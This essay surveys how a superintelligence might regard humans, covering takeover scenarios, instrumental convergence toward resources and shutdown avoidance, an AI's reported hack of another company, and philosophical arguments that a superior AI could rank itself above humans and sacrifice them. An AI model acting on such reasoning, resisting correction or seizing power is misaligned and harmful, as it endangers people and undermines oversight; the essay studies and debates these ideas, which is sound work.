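# How a Superintelligent AI Might Regard Humans, and What That Means for Human Survival and Shares of Resources

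## Five attitudes a superintelligence could take toward humans

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. None exists yet, though several companies are trying to build one. If a superintelligence held most of the world's power, its attitude toward humans would largely determine whether they survived and what share of resources they received. It might give human interests the same weight as everyone else's, look down on humans, disregard them, keep them because they were useful, or want them to suffer.

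People today often don't need to know how a stronger party regards them. A mining company pays the farmer whose land it wants because the farmer can refuse, sell to someone else or sue. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson 2025) models this with an AI that wants zinc to make paperclips and humans who own the zinc. The AI can trade or steal. It gains most by stealing if the humans do nothing, less by trading, and least by stealing and being punished. So even an AI that cares nothing for humans will trade, provided the humans can punish theft and would find it worthwhile. Without that threat, in this simplest version, the AI does better by stealing. Thompson argues that other restraints, such as rivalry between AIs, can outlast the threat of punishment, but they too depend on what the AI wants. Once humans cannot enforce a bargain or a law, how the AI treats them therefore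 depends on its own goals.

In its position statement *The Problem* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* reported in September 2026 that Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. People disagree over such figures partly because they disagree about how likely humans are to lose control of AI and what it would then want to do with humans.

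### Attitude as a weight in decisions

The word "attitude" suggests feeling, and a superintelligence may have no feelings. A chess program gives great weight to its queen without being fond of it. In the same way, an AI's attitude toward humans can simply be the weight that their good or harm carries when the AI chooses what to do. Suppose it ranks outcomes by the sum

*G* + *wH*,

where *H* measures how well humans fare, *G* measures how far the AI achieves everything else it aims at, and *w* is the weight on human welfare. A positive *w* means that the AI would give up some of *G* to make humans better off. A negative *w* means that it would pay to make them worse off.

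In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) guards against a similar confusion over the word "drive". He observes that most people file their tax returns because doing so serves their other goals, and nobody would call this a drive. In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, Van Belle (2026) asks how a superintelligence would judge humanity, but assumes that it is sentient and has moral beliefs. A superintelligence could give humans weight in its decisions without being sentient or having moral beliefs, so the question also arises for a system with no inner life.

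An agent values something *terminally* when it wants the thing for its own sake, and *instrumentally* when it wants the thing as a means to something else. Most people value health terminally and medicine instrumentally. In the formula, the weight *w* covers only terminal value. Humans can also have instrumental value to an AI, through *G*, if they help bring about other things it wants.

### Telling the five apart

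Equal concern means giving the same weight to the similar interests of every being that counts morally. It can still lead to unequal shares, as when a doctor who cares equally about two patients spends the night with the sicker one. It also allows favouring one being over another. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe moral status as counting morally in one's own right, and they note that someone could save a human before a bird without giving the human a higher moral status. The human may have more at stake in staying alive. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence with equal concern might sometimes save another AI before a human.

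A condescending agent ranks humans below AIs. If a human and an AI suffered exactly the same pain and there was only one remedy, it would treat the AI first because of that rank, whereas an agent with equal concern would have no reason to prefer either. Van Belle expects a superintelligence to hold a similar view, the "gradualist principle", under which beings with less sentience get fewer rights, privileges and resources. Van Belle has high confidence in the principle but acknowledges that no empirical evidence supports it.

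A superintelligence could look down on humans and still care about them a great deal. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has proposed building "maternal instincts" into AI, so that it values people as a mother values a far less capable child. Rafizadeh's *What if superintelligence were to make the world a better place?* takes up the idea. A mother may put her child's welfare above her own and still decide when the child goes to bed. An AI that treated people this way would give high weight to their welfare and low weight to their *choices*, and a single number *w* can't represent both weights.

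With indifference, *w* is zero. *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reproduces the physicist Stephen Hawking's example of someone who runs a hydroelectric project and floods an anthill without hating ants. The same could be true of a builder who levels an anthill to lay foundations. An indifferent builder may well have a low opinion of ants, but a kindly condescending one would spend at least a penny to shift the foundations for their sake. If condescension means that beings of lower rank count for nothing, it leads to the same treatment as indifference.

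In instrumental tolerance, *w* is still zero, but humans add to *G*, so the AI has a reason to keep them alive. A beekeeper who keeps hives only for the honey cares no more for insects than the builder does, but still keeps the bees alive. From outside, this attitude can look just like concern until circumstances change. Bostrom imagines an AI whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. For a time, promoting human welfare might be the best way to get more decimals, but the AI's behaviour would change as soon as it expected to get more by destroying humanity.

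A hostile AI would place negative weight on human welfare. An engineer who is indifferent to ants will flood an anthill that is in the way but otherwise leave it alone, whereas someone who hates ants will go after them wherever they are. Killing is therefore weak evidence of hostility. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), which summarises scenarios from Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, includes one in which an AI gets rid of humans because it judges them a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources. An indifferent AI could make any of those judgements. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, similarly distinguishes killing to gain or keep power, killing as a by-product of industrial growth, and killing because the AI actively wants people dead. The *Notes* treat the last as unlikely but possible, because humans are so prominent in an AI's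 training that it could end up with preferences specifically about them.

### Misalignment and takeover

A *misaligned* AI is one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, in ways that affect its actions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) instead defines misalignment as behaviour that conflicts with the intentions of developers, users, communities or society, such as resisting shutdown. Thompson's model uses a much narrower definition, in which a misaligned AI puts zero weight on human welfare. This makes the model tractable, but it makes one of the five attitudes part of the definition.

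Under the usual definitions, we can infer little about an AI's regard for people from the fact that it is misaligned. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that a system that valued humans drinking green tea slightly too much would be misaligned. It might otherwise be devoted to them. Conversely, an aligned AI could faithfully carry out the intentions of a developer who cared nothing for most other people. CBS News reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, has warned of superintelligences obedient to "a tiny handful of people".

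Sufficient safety measures might still contain an unaligned system, as Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, so misalignment does not by itself mean that humans have lost control. In an *AI takeover*, containment has failed completely, and misaligned AIs seize effectively all power by means other than deals with humans that they keep. The exception for such deals follows Redwood Research's definition, and it matters because an AI that bought its power and honoured the contracts would leave humans with something to bargain with. The definition leaves open what happens to people after a takeover, much of which would depend on the AI's attitude.

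### Why intelligence may not settle the matter

Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. It is the standard reply to the claim that a sufficiently intelligent being would see why humans matter. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and an agent can use that skill for any purpose, including counting the grains of sand on a beach.

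The thesis could hold even if there are moral facts that move anyone who fully grasps them, because a system could plan superbly while lacking whatever faculty it takes to grasp them. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be very good at getting what he wants. Bostrom allows for exceptions in extreme cases. A very simple mind could not hold very complex goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

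Critics reject such a clean separation between intelligence and goals, and *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) treats it as unrealistic. Even if Bostrom is right, his thesis covers only which minds are possible, not how likely any of the five attitudes is. He adds that giving an AI a goal that respects humans is not necessarily easy just because it is possible in principle.

### What most goals have in common

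*Instrumental convergence* is the idea that very different goals may call for the same means, because most goals are easier to reach for an agent that gains resources and avoids shutdown. An AI has a reason to keep running until its work is done, even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. It also has a reason to stop people from changing its goals, because it would then no longer work toward its current ones. Energy, materials and computing power help with nearly any goal. Bostrom argues that even an AI asked for just 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources if doing so had no downside, since it could always use them to recheck the count.

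How well this predicts behaviour is disputed. Thorstad separates three increasingly strong claims that writers often merge: that power would help with many goals, that many intelligent agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far as to disempower humanity permanently. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare, fairness and the law matter too. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) also finds that instrumental convergence has limited predictive value, since one cannot always tell which option brings more power without knowing what the agent wants. Tarsney makes an exception for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, which would include a superintelligence on the verge of takeover. If Thorstad and Tarsney are both right, resource-seeking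 is easiest to predict where outside restraints are weakest, and giving some weight to human welfare is one of the few things that could still limit it.

There is little experimental evidence so far. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of traits that could lead to loss of control, in models available up to mid-2025, and rated self-preservation "weakly plausible". That rating describes the strength of the evidence, not a probability. CBS News cites a later incident in which a model being tested at OpenAI went rogue and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face.

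### What would be justified and what would happen

The attitude a superintelligence would be justified in taking toward humans (a normative question) can differ from the one it would actually take (a predictive question). Suppose a philosopher proved that equal pains matter equally, whoever feels them. An AI whose goal was to calculate pi could accept the proof and still go on calculating. And even if everyone came to expect a superintelligence to take everything, that would not make the taking just. Bostrom makes the related point that a system may fail every moral standard and still be powerful enough to reshape the world.

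It is easy to confuse how a superintelligence ought to treat humans with how it will treat them. Van Belle thinks a superintelligence might hold several principles, including the precautionary one that it is better to protect beings whose sentience is uncertain than to risk making them suffer. That is a respectable view about what an agent *ought* to do, but it is a reason to expect a superintelligence to act that way only if moral reasons motivate it. If they do, moral arguments are evidence about how it will behave. The question of how it ought to act matters to developers either way, because they have to choose which attitude to aim for.

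### What each attitude might bring

Even if an AI held effectively all power, that alone would not determine what happened to humans. In Conn's summary of Tegmark's scenarios, an omnipotent "Zookeeper" keeps some humans, who lament their fate, while the "Conquerors" keep none. The entries below are hypotheses about what each attitude would lead to, and arguments or evidence could overturn any of them.

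| Attitude | Likely share of resources for humans | Likely effect on human survival |
|---|---|---|
| Equal concern | Substantial, but smaller if AIs are very numerous or have greater needs | Humans probably survive |
| Condescension | Anything from a generous allowance under the AI's management to scraps | Good under protective care, doubtful under neglect or exploitation |
| Indifference | Whatever the AI has no use for, possibly nothing | Humans probably die as a side effect of other projects |
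| Instrumental tolerance | Enough to keep humans useful | Some or all survive for as long as they are useful |
| Hostility | Nothing, or only what serves to harm them | Extinction, or survival in conditions as bad as death |

An AI might also fall between the rows, with a *small concern* for humans, meaning a terminal preference for their good to which it devotes only a minute fraction of its resources. Redwood Research argues that this could be enough to keep people alive through the AI's industrial expansion, because sparing them would take few resources, though it would probably do little to prevent killing during the takeover.

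## Whether greater capacities would give an AI higher moral standing than humans

A superintelligence that ranked humans below itself might simply be prejudiced, like someone who believes that one race is worth more than another. But the ranking might also be correct. Most people rank sheep below humans and see no prejudice in it. When they explain why, they usually point to what human minds can do, and a superintelligence could point to its own mind in the same way. Its argument would have four steps:

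1. A being's moral status depends on capacities such as reason or sentience.
2. The more of such a capacity a being has, the higher its status.
3. A superintelligence would have far more of it than any human.
4. It can be permissible to sacrifice a being of lower status to benefit one of higher status.

If all four are true, a superintelligence could sacrifice humans for its own benefit without doing wrong, just as most people think medical researchers may sacrifice monkeys for human benefit. Philosophers developed much of this argument, and many of the replies, while debating whether drugs or genetic engineering could produce people who matter more than ordinary people. AI was a side issue in that debate, but the reasoning depends on capacities, so it applies to any machine that has them.

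### Which capacities count

Basing moral status on species rather than capacities would make humans' top rank more secure, but it is hard to accept. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* (2021) recounts the philosopher Jeff McMahan's example of a "superchimp", a chimpanzee that has acquired the mind of a ten-year-old child, say through gene editing. It seems to deserve the protection a ten-year-old gets, though it is still a chimpanzee. In *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, Schwitzgebel (2023) relies on the more general principle that if two beings deserve different degrees of moral consideration, some relevant difference between them must explain why. Schwitzgebel regards it as bigotry to count species as such a difference, because an AI friend might be just like a human one in every psychological and social respect that matters.

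Philosophers disagree about which capacities matter for moral status. Some propose the ability to will, to plan ahead or to be aware of oneself, and others the capacity to care or to take part in communal relationships. Utilitarians look to pleasure and suffering, which a superintelligence might feel no more than humans do, or not at all. Schwitzgebel assumes that an AI with no conscious experience falls far short of being a person, whatever its abilities. Kantians emphasize practical reason, which includes being able to answer to others for one's actions, and which skill at planning doesn't guarantee. So we can safely say that a superintelligence would have far more of the relevant capacity only if moral status rests on general cognitive skill. The rest of the argument is still worth testing by supposing that a superintelligence is conscious and exceeds humans in whatever matters.

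### Why people differ in ability but not in rank

If moral status rose steadily with reason, people who reason well would outrank people who reason badly, and almost nobody accepts that. The political philosopher John Rawls explained human equality with the idea of a *range property*, which is the property of falling within a certain range of something that varies. Points inside a circle lie at different distances from its centre, but all are equally inside it. Similarly, Rawls thought that people vary in their capacities for a sense of justice and for a conception of their own good, but that everyone who has these capacities to a minimum degree has the same claim to justice.

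In symbols, let *S*(*c*) be the status of a being whose capacity is *c*. In the ranking argument, *S* keeps rising as *c* rises. If status depends on a range property, *S* jumps at a threshold *t* and stays flat from there on:

*S*(*c*) = full status, for every *c* ≥ *t*.

A superintelligence would lie a long way to the right of humans on this graph, but no higher.

The claim that moral status stops rising above a threshold needs a defence, because reason was supposed to be what gave people their status. *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer* (Gray, 2020) reports an objection by the philosopher Stan Husi. On the threshold view, someone at the threshold who loses a little of the capacity loses a lot of status, but someone who gains the same amount gains none. Husi finds this asymmetry too implausible to take seriously, though he still thinks that everyone deserves full respect.

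In *Respect and the Basis of Equality* (2011), the political philosopher Ian Carter argues that respecting persons means treating them as "opaque" and attending only to their outward features as agents. *Basic Equality Revisited* (2021) specifies that once people are above a minimum threshold, respect means not acting on assessments of their basic capacities as agents. An election official may know that one voter has studied every party's programme and that another has tossed a coin, but each of them gets one ballot. Carter doesn't deny that such differences exist, but he thinks people above the threshold have equal standing because respect gives us a reason to disregard them.

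Taken strictly, opacity respect could forbid many of the judgements people make about each other every day. In *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy* (2019), Carter distinguishes a version that binds only the state, in its dealings with citizens, from a "twofold" version. In the twofold version, individuals must also show this respect for one another's basic capacities, and the state must extend it to certain non-basic capacities.

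Suppose a superintelligence can see every human capacity exactly, including how often each person gives in to temptation, misjudges a risk or loses track of an argument. Carter's 2021 version concerns what one *acts on* and doesn't require ignorance, so the superintelligence could still respect people by declining to use what it knows. Judges do something similar when they set aside evidence they have seen but may not consider. But a judge has to publish reasons, which an appeal court can review, whereas humans might have no way to check what a superintelligence was setting aside.

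The threshold causes more trouble because someone has to decide where it lies. Human societies have set it low enough for nearly every adult to pass. Carter holds that societies construct people's status and ought to base it on the range property, but a society consisting mostly of AIs could follow that advice and set the threshold far above the human range. Its members would then avoid assessing each other's capacities while freely assessing those of humans. Opacity respect gives beings above a threshold a reason not to rank one another, but it doesn't by itself put the threshold within human reach.

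If the threshold does stay at a human level, Carter's view would place heavy demands on a superintelligence. An AI with most of the world's power would resemble a state more than a neighbour, so under the twofold version it would have to disregard more about people than they must disregard about each other. This would rule out much well-meant management of people's lives. For example, the AI could not overrule someone's choice of career merely because it saw how badly that person had reasoned about it.

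### Whether any status lies above personhood

The debate over *post-persons*, hypothetical beings with a higher moral status than ordinary persons, is about whether moral status keeps rising as capacities increase beyond those of ordinary persons. It began with Allen Buchanan's *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009). Buchanan defends the "moral equality assumption" that everyone with the characteristics sufficient for being a person has the same moral status. On the Kantian view he favours, those characteristics come down to the capacity to give reasons to others and to heed theirs. Someone with more of that capacity would be an enhanced person with the same moral status as other persons. Others must reason with anyone who has the capacity instead of manipulating her, and they need a special justification to coerce her. Buchanan can't think of a comparable protection that a being could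 gain by having more of it. He grants that a failure of imagination proves nothing, but thinks that anyone who believes in a higher threshold should be able to describe it.

Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?*, argues that post-persons are possible and that they could justifiably sacrifice ordinary people for large benefits. He borrows Thomas Douglas's distinction between strong and weak thresholds. Above a *strong* threshold, no improvement in a capacity raises status, while above a *weak* threshold, moderate improvements make no difference but very large ones might. Language schools use weak thresholds when they sort students into introductory, intermediate and advanced classes. Students in the intermediate class vary in ability, but one who improves enough moves up. On the graph, *S* would be flat from *t* to some higher point *u* and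 then jump again. If all humans fall between *t* and *u*, they have equal status, but a superintelligence above *u* could still outrank them. Human equality therefore cannot show which kind of threshold is right.

Agar also explains why nobody can describe what lies at *u*. If the criterion is a cognitive capacity, then properly understanding it takes that capacity, so anyone who understood it would already be a post-person. Similarly, understanding Gödel's incompleteness theorem takes the ability to work through the key steps of the proof. His evidence that a status above persons exists is inductive. Rocks have no moral status, sentient animals have some and persons have more. Practical reason, like mathematics, seems to have no upper limit. Since the part of the scale that humans know has three levels, Agar thinks the vast part beyond it probably has at least one. He would leave the verdict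 to cognitively superior beings, just as he accepts from better mathematicians that 0.999… equals 1, although it still seems absurd to him.

Agar considers this induction stronger than the case for intelligent aliens, which rests on a single inhabited planet. But three cases are still very few, and the beings who identified these levels put themselves at the top. Each known step also has its own explanation. Animals, unlike rocks, can feel, and persons can answer for their actions in a way that animals can't. Without a similar explanation for a further step, the known steps are weak evidence that there is one.

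David DeGrazia took up Buchanan's challenge to describe post-persons. In his story, set in 2145, genetic enhancement has produced people who typically learn ten or twelve languages, judge as well under stress as at leisure and are always impartial when morality requires it. They act against their better judgement so rarely that they consider anyone who does so psychologically disordered. To them, ordinary humans are haphazard moral agents. Buchanan can say that haphazard agents are still accountable. But a well-trained dog is also slightly accountable, since its owner can expect it to come when called, and nobody thinks this makes it a person's equal. DeGrazia concludes that post-persons would have about as much justification for ranking themselves above persons as persons have for ranking themselves above animals.

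Buchanan thought DeGrazia's post-persons would be more admirable than humans but would not have a higher moral status, and he said that even the cleverest dog is not accountable for reasons. DeGrazia would have to either say where the new threshold lies or let status vary with every difference in accountability, which would also rank some humans above others.

DeGrazia tentatively leans toward abolishing levels of moral status. All sentient beings would have the same status, and any justified difference in treatment would come from differences in their interests, capacities and circumstances. If four people and a dog are in a sinking lifeboat and one of them must go overboard, it may be right to choose the dog because it has less to lose by dying. Equal status may not help humans much, however. Douglas pointed out that beings with many more interests, or much stronger ones, could still have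 a claim to far more than humans. Hospitals might rightly deny humans basic treatment to pay for sophisticated treatment for these beings. He added that people's wish not to be outranked is no evidence that all beings have equal status.

David Wasserman questions Agar's deference to superior minds. He doubts that expert reasoning can settle moral questions the way it settles mathematical ones. Agar relies on the philosopher Michael Smith, who holds that true moral claims are those that fully rational and informed people would accept. Wasserman replies that Smith's only evidence is the gradual agreement people have reached about slavery, workers' and women's rights, and democracy. Wasserman also doubts that enhanced beings would conclude that they rank above ordinary humans. Smith's examples give that doubt some support, since in each of them people came to reject a ranking that many had once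 thought natural.

Michael Hauskeller objects that talk of moral status is mostly shorthand for differences in capacity that strike people as morally relevant. Rocks have no moral status because they cannot feel or think, so nothing anyone does can hurt them. If Hauskeller is right, a superintelligence that claimed a higher status than humans would have to name the capacity behind its claim and show why that capacity mattered morally.

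### Schwitzgebel's three routes to superhuman standing

In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, Schwitzgebel looks for grounds on which some future being might matter more than a human. It might have much more of something that already counts, such as pleasure and pain, rational capacity, or the ability to flourish in friendship, work and play. The obstacle he sees is that people already accept one another as moral equals despite such differences. Mercurial people feel more joy and more misery than even-tempered ones, and some people are unusually rational or productive, yet nobody normally says that they deserve more moral consideration. This suggests that some level of these capacities is enough for full standing, and that a superintelligence would not gain higher standing by exceeding it, however far.

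Schwitzgebel sees two ways past the obstacle. The AI might have so much more of the capacity that the difference becomes a difference in kind, which would put it beyond Agar's point *u*. Or it might have the same standing as humans in principle but deserve greater weight in practice, just as utilitarians prioritize humans over mice because humans have richer experiences at stake.

An AI might also have higher moral standing because it has a capacity that humans lack and can't conceive of, as a sea turtle can't conceive of cryptocurrency. Turtles can perhaps feel pleasure and pain but cannot follow moral norms. Humans can do both, and an AI might do both and have some further property, which Schwitzgebel calls Z. People who think only one thing matters morally, such as pleasure, can dismiss Z, but those who think several things matter have no clear reason to believe that humans have them all.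 The possibility is hard to act on because humans couldn't tell whether a superintelligence that claimed to have Z was right, mistaken or lying.

Equality can also be hard to apply when there is no clear way to count persons. Humans have one person per body, so "one person, one point" is usually easy to apply, but future AI persons might copy themselves, merge or overlap. Schwitzgebel imagines a "fission-fusion monster" that splits into a hundred copies whenever it likes and later merges back together. There may be no definite answer to whether it deserves the consideration due to one person, a hundred or some number in between. The same problem arises for a huge system that does as much as several humans but has no clear internal divisions. Schwitzgebel suggests that such beings might, for some purposes, get more consideration than one human, which would give them a partly superhuman standing.

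This last route requires no unknown property, and conscious AIs no cleverer than humans could raise the counting problem as soon as they could copy themselves. They could also exploit it by splitting up before a vote or a distribution of resources and merging again afterwards.

### Why greater powers might weaken a claim

Gray proposes the reverse ranking, in which beings more vulnerable to harm have higher moral status and get more protection. Gray predicts that radically enhanced people will control their mental states directly, perhaps through implants that use light to switch particular brain cells on and off. They will be able to turn down pain, fear and humiliation. On a sinking ship like the *Titanic*, Gray argues, ordinary passengers should board the lifeboats first, because the enhanced could face the freezing water without terror or pain and would have experienced more in the same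 number of years.

A superintelligence could be even less vulnerable than Gray's passengers. If it kept backups, it might lose only a few hours of memory if the machine it ran on were destroyed. It would then rank well below any human by Gray's standard.

Gray may well be right about the lifeboats, but not necessarily because of status. If the enhanced passengers have less to suffer, DeGrazia's view, which has no levels of status, could also put them last. Making vulnerability the source of status is also awkward. Gray cites Jo Cameron, a 71-year-old who experiences little anxiety and described childbirth as a tickle, as evidence that people don't need much pain, but few would accept that Cameron matters less than her neighbours. Gray can answer that status changes only when vulnerability changes along many dimensions at once. Animals are a harder case because many of them seem more vulnerable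 than humans. Gray replies that their inner lives are probably much less rich than ours, but this makes mental capacity a ground of status again, and by that measure a superintelligence might rank very high.

### What a higher status would permit

If a superintelligence had higher moral standing than humans, what it could rightly do to them would depend on how much higher its standing was. In *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, McMahan (2009) observes that hardly anyone thinks killing an innocent person is always wrong, since most people would allow it to save enough others. He assumes for the sake of argument that "enough" means about a thousand. He then imagines "supra-persons", who live longer than we do, have a greater capacity for well-being, and have psychological capacities that exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest animals.

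| Who is killed | Who is saved | Lives needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary person | Ordinary persons | About 1,000 |
| One ordinary person | Supra-persons | Perhaps 900 or 950 |
| One supra-person | Ordinary persons | Perhaps 1,100 or 2,000 |

The numbers are only illustrations, but they show that a higher status need not be much higher. Measured against the threshold of a thousand, a supra-person here counts for between 1.05 and 2 ordinary people, a far smaller gap than most people see between themselves and a sheep.

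McMahan also gives a reason to doubt that supra-persons would have higher moral status than ordinary people. Some human beings have cognitive capacities no higher than those of certain animals, and most people believe that these humans have the same moral status as everyone else. If so large a difference in capacities doesn't affect status, a similar difference above the human range may not either. Conversely, McMahan notes, someone convinced that supra-persons would outrank ordinary people would have to explain why the difference at the lower end doesn't affect status.

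Agar expects higher status to permit much more than McMahan's examples suggest. Emergencies in which one person must die to save many are rare, but chances to gain a great benefit by sacrificing someone, which he calls *supreme opportunities*, are far more common. At present it is wrong to sacrifice a person for such a benefit, for example in a lethal medical experiment, however useful the results. Agar considers two explanations. One is that persons have practical reason, which they would still have after post-persons arrived. The other is that persons have the highest status of anyone involved, a position they would then lose. He prefers the second explanation because it fits how people treat everything they rank below themselves, including the rhesus monkeys they kill in medical research.

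The same pattern applies to sharing benefits. Monkeys have suffered in research on Parkinson's disease, but doctors would consider giving them an expensive new therapy only after treating every human patient. Agar infers that post-persons would likewise give benefits to humans only after meeting all their own needs, so humans would have to hope there was enough for everyone.

Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, finds a flaw in this comparison. Agar assumes that post-persons would treat humans only in morally justified ways, but people often mistreat animals, so the right comparison is with a world where people had always treated animals as morality allows. Animals in that world might be no worse off than if people had never existed, depending on how much compensation morality requires for the harms people inflict. Douglas also thinks it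 could be right to create post-persons at humans' expense, because post-persons' lives might be extremely rich and fulfilling.

*Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* argues that an unproven claim to higher status could also lead to human deaths. Suppose a rescuer can save either a human or a cognitively superior being, and believes that the other being's status might be higher than the human's and is certainly no lower. Saving the human is then the only choice that could be wrong, so the rescuer should let the human die. This argument works only if the human can't have the stronger claim. If there is even a small chance that Gray is right about vulnerability, either choice could be wrong, and the rescuer has to weigh the probabilities.

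### If the ranking argument fails, and if it succeeds

If moral status stops rising at a threshold that humans reach, or has no levels at all, humans have a moral claim equal to a superintelligence's. A superintelligence that regarded humans as having lower status would be making a moral mistake, possibly knowingly. An equal claim would not guarantee humans an equal share of resources.

If the ranking argument succeeds, a superintelligence could correctly rank humans below itself, but it could still wrong them. Most people who rank animals below themselves condemn cruelty to them, and a superintelligence that ruined human lives for trivial gains would be open to the same criticism. But humans might lose the protection they now give each other against being sacrificed for someone else's benefit. They could not regain it by pointing out that they think, feel and make plans, since the ranking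 would already account for those capacities. Agar concludes that humans would have no legitimate complaint against post-persons who sacrificed them in line with a correct ranking. Their complaint would be against whoever chose to create such beings.

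## Whether a superintelligence would reason its way to concern for humans

Even if humans have as strong a moral claim as a superintelligence, the claim protects them only if the superintelligence acts on it. Some people expect that it would, because it would reason so well. That hope rests on four claims:

1. There are moral truths, which hold whatever anyone thinks of them.
2. A good enough reasoner will find them.
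3. Finding them will move the reasoner to act on them.
4. They require concern for humans.

If all four were true, developers could concentrate on making an AI intelligent and leave the ethics to it. Most of the dispute is about the step from knowing what is right to doing it, and Dung (2024) attacks that step in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*

### Moral truths, and who could find them

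People who believe in moral truths of this kind are *moral realists*. In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) compares morality on this view to mathematics. A human, an alien and an AI can all prove the same theorem, and they might likewise agree about right and wrong. Sekatskaya gives this only "a decent chance", because it is still unclear what the moral truths are and how anyone discovers them.

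Moral anti-realists think there are no objective moral truths to discover. In the simplest version, "better" just means "what I prefer", so a superintelligence could reason flawlessly and end up with a more consistent version of its original preferences. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay mostly about future people, argues that without objective truths even very long reflection would probably not bring everyone to the same view. Two people might both become utilitarians and still disagree about which experiences are best, with no fact to settle the disagreement. Present moral agreement is weak evidence against this, because people have reflected relatively little so far and their views may diverge as they reflect much more. An AI might not even start with values similar to ours.

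If there are moral truths, a superintelligence would plausibly find them, since moral reasoning is a cognitive task. Thorstad, who is sceptical of arguments that AI will disempower humanity, says we can't simply assume such a system would have a primitive understanding of morality.

If natural selection would have given people their moral beliefs whether or not those beliefs were true, then the beliefs are poor evidence of moral truth, and an AI that learned ethics from human writing would start from the same poor evidence. Dale and Saad argue in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that such reasoning makes it hard even to state the problem of aligning AI with the right values. A superintelligence might correct for evolution's influence and discover moral truths, or it might conclude that there are none.

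### Why knowledge might leave goals unchanged

*What might superintelligences value?* (Oxford University Press) traces the disagreement over motivation to the eighteenth-century philosophers David Hume and Immanuel Kant. Hume held that beliefs alone don't move anyone to act. On his view, a man who learns that his glass contains poison will put it down only if he wants to live. Kantians think that some things are worth wanting and others aren't. If so, knowledge should change what rational beings want, and their desires should eventually converge.

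Bostrom draws on Hume to support the orthogonality thesis, the claim that intelligence and goals can vary independently. If beliefs and desires are separate, as Hume thought, then no amount of learning guarantees a particular desire. But the thesis could hold even if Hume were wrong. Bostrom describes a superb planner that never grasps the moral facts, an agent whose moral beliefs motivate it less than some stronger desire, and an AI so alien that nothing in it corresponds to beliefs and desires.

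*The domain of orthogonality* disputes this defence, arguing that if moral truths motivate by themselves, a large share of the combinations of goals and intelligence is impossible. This argument has some force against the idea that an agent might never form the relevant moral beliefs, because it would be strange for a system to master physics, economics and the whole literature of ethics and miss only the beliefs that would change its goals. It has less force against the idea that a stronger desire might override the motivation those beliefs provide, since people often feel motivated by a moral belief and still do something else.

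Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the usual argument for AI risk relies on two meanings of "intelligence". People who imagine losing control of AI picture a *general* intelligence that can do whatever humans can, only better. But the claim that any goal is compatible with any intelligence refers to *instrumental* intelligence, or skill at reaching a given goal. Humans can also question their goals. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see that this was a poor way to spend a life, and a mind that surpassed humans in general should be able to do the same.

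Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that a superintelligence could question its goals, but argues that it would judge any new goal by the goals it already has. Suppose an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It still wants paperclips, so it would choose whichever goal would lead to more of them, which is nearly always its present one. Häggström's exception involves a stronger AI that threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the first AI adopts the new goal, and promises 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The first AI would then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips. Bostrom allows for other exceptions. An agent might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others would trade with it, or it might already have the final goal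 of becoming compassionate.

Humans seem to change their final goals more freely than this. Dung suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise either. But a hunger striker lets another aim outweigh the drive to eat, and that aim looks like a final goal, quite possibly one that came from reflection. Dung's other suggestion, that people and AIs may differ in how they get their goals, is easier to defend. If they do differ, the fact that humans revise their goals is only weak evidence that a superintelligence would.

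### Dung's answer to the moral optimists

Dung considers two arguments that a superintelligence would be moral. The first is that intelligence and morality develop together. The philosopher Peter Railton points to the cognitive deficits of psychopaths and suggests that learning to respond to ethically relevant features of the world may be closely connected to learning to respond to the world in general. If so, a system that became very intelligent would probably become moral too. In a summary of the paper, Dung also cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception. But those scientists also had parents, friends and a capacity for pity, so we can't infer from their record what intelligence does without such things.

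Dung replies that a superintelligence could give the best available answer to any moral question and have no interest in acting on it. Railton's word "responsive" can refer to either the ability to recognize moral considerations or the motivation to act on them. A con artist, for example, can accurately recognize a widow's loneliness without wanting to help her. The optimistic conclusion requires evidence that intelligence brings the motivation as well as the ability, and studies of psychopaths can't easily provide that for minds built in a completely different way.

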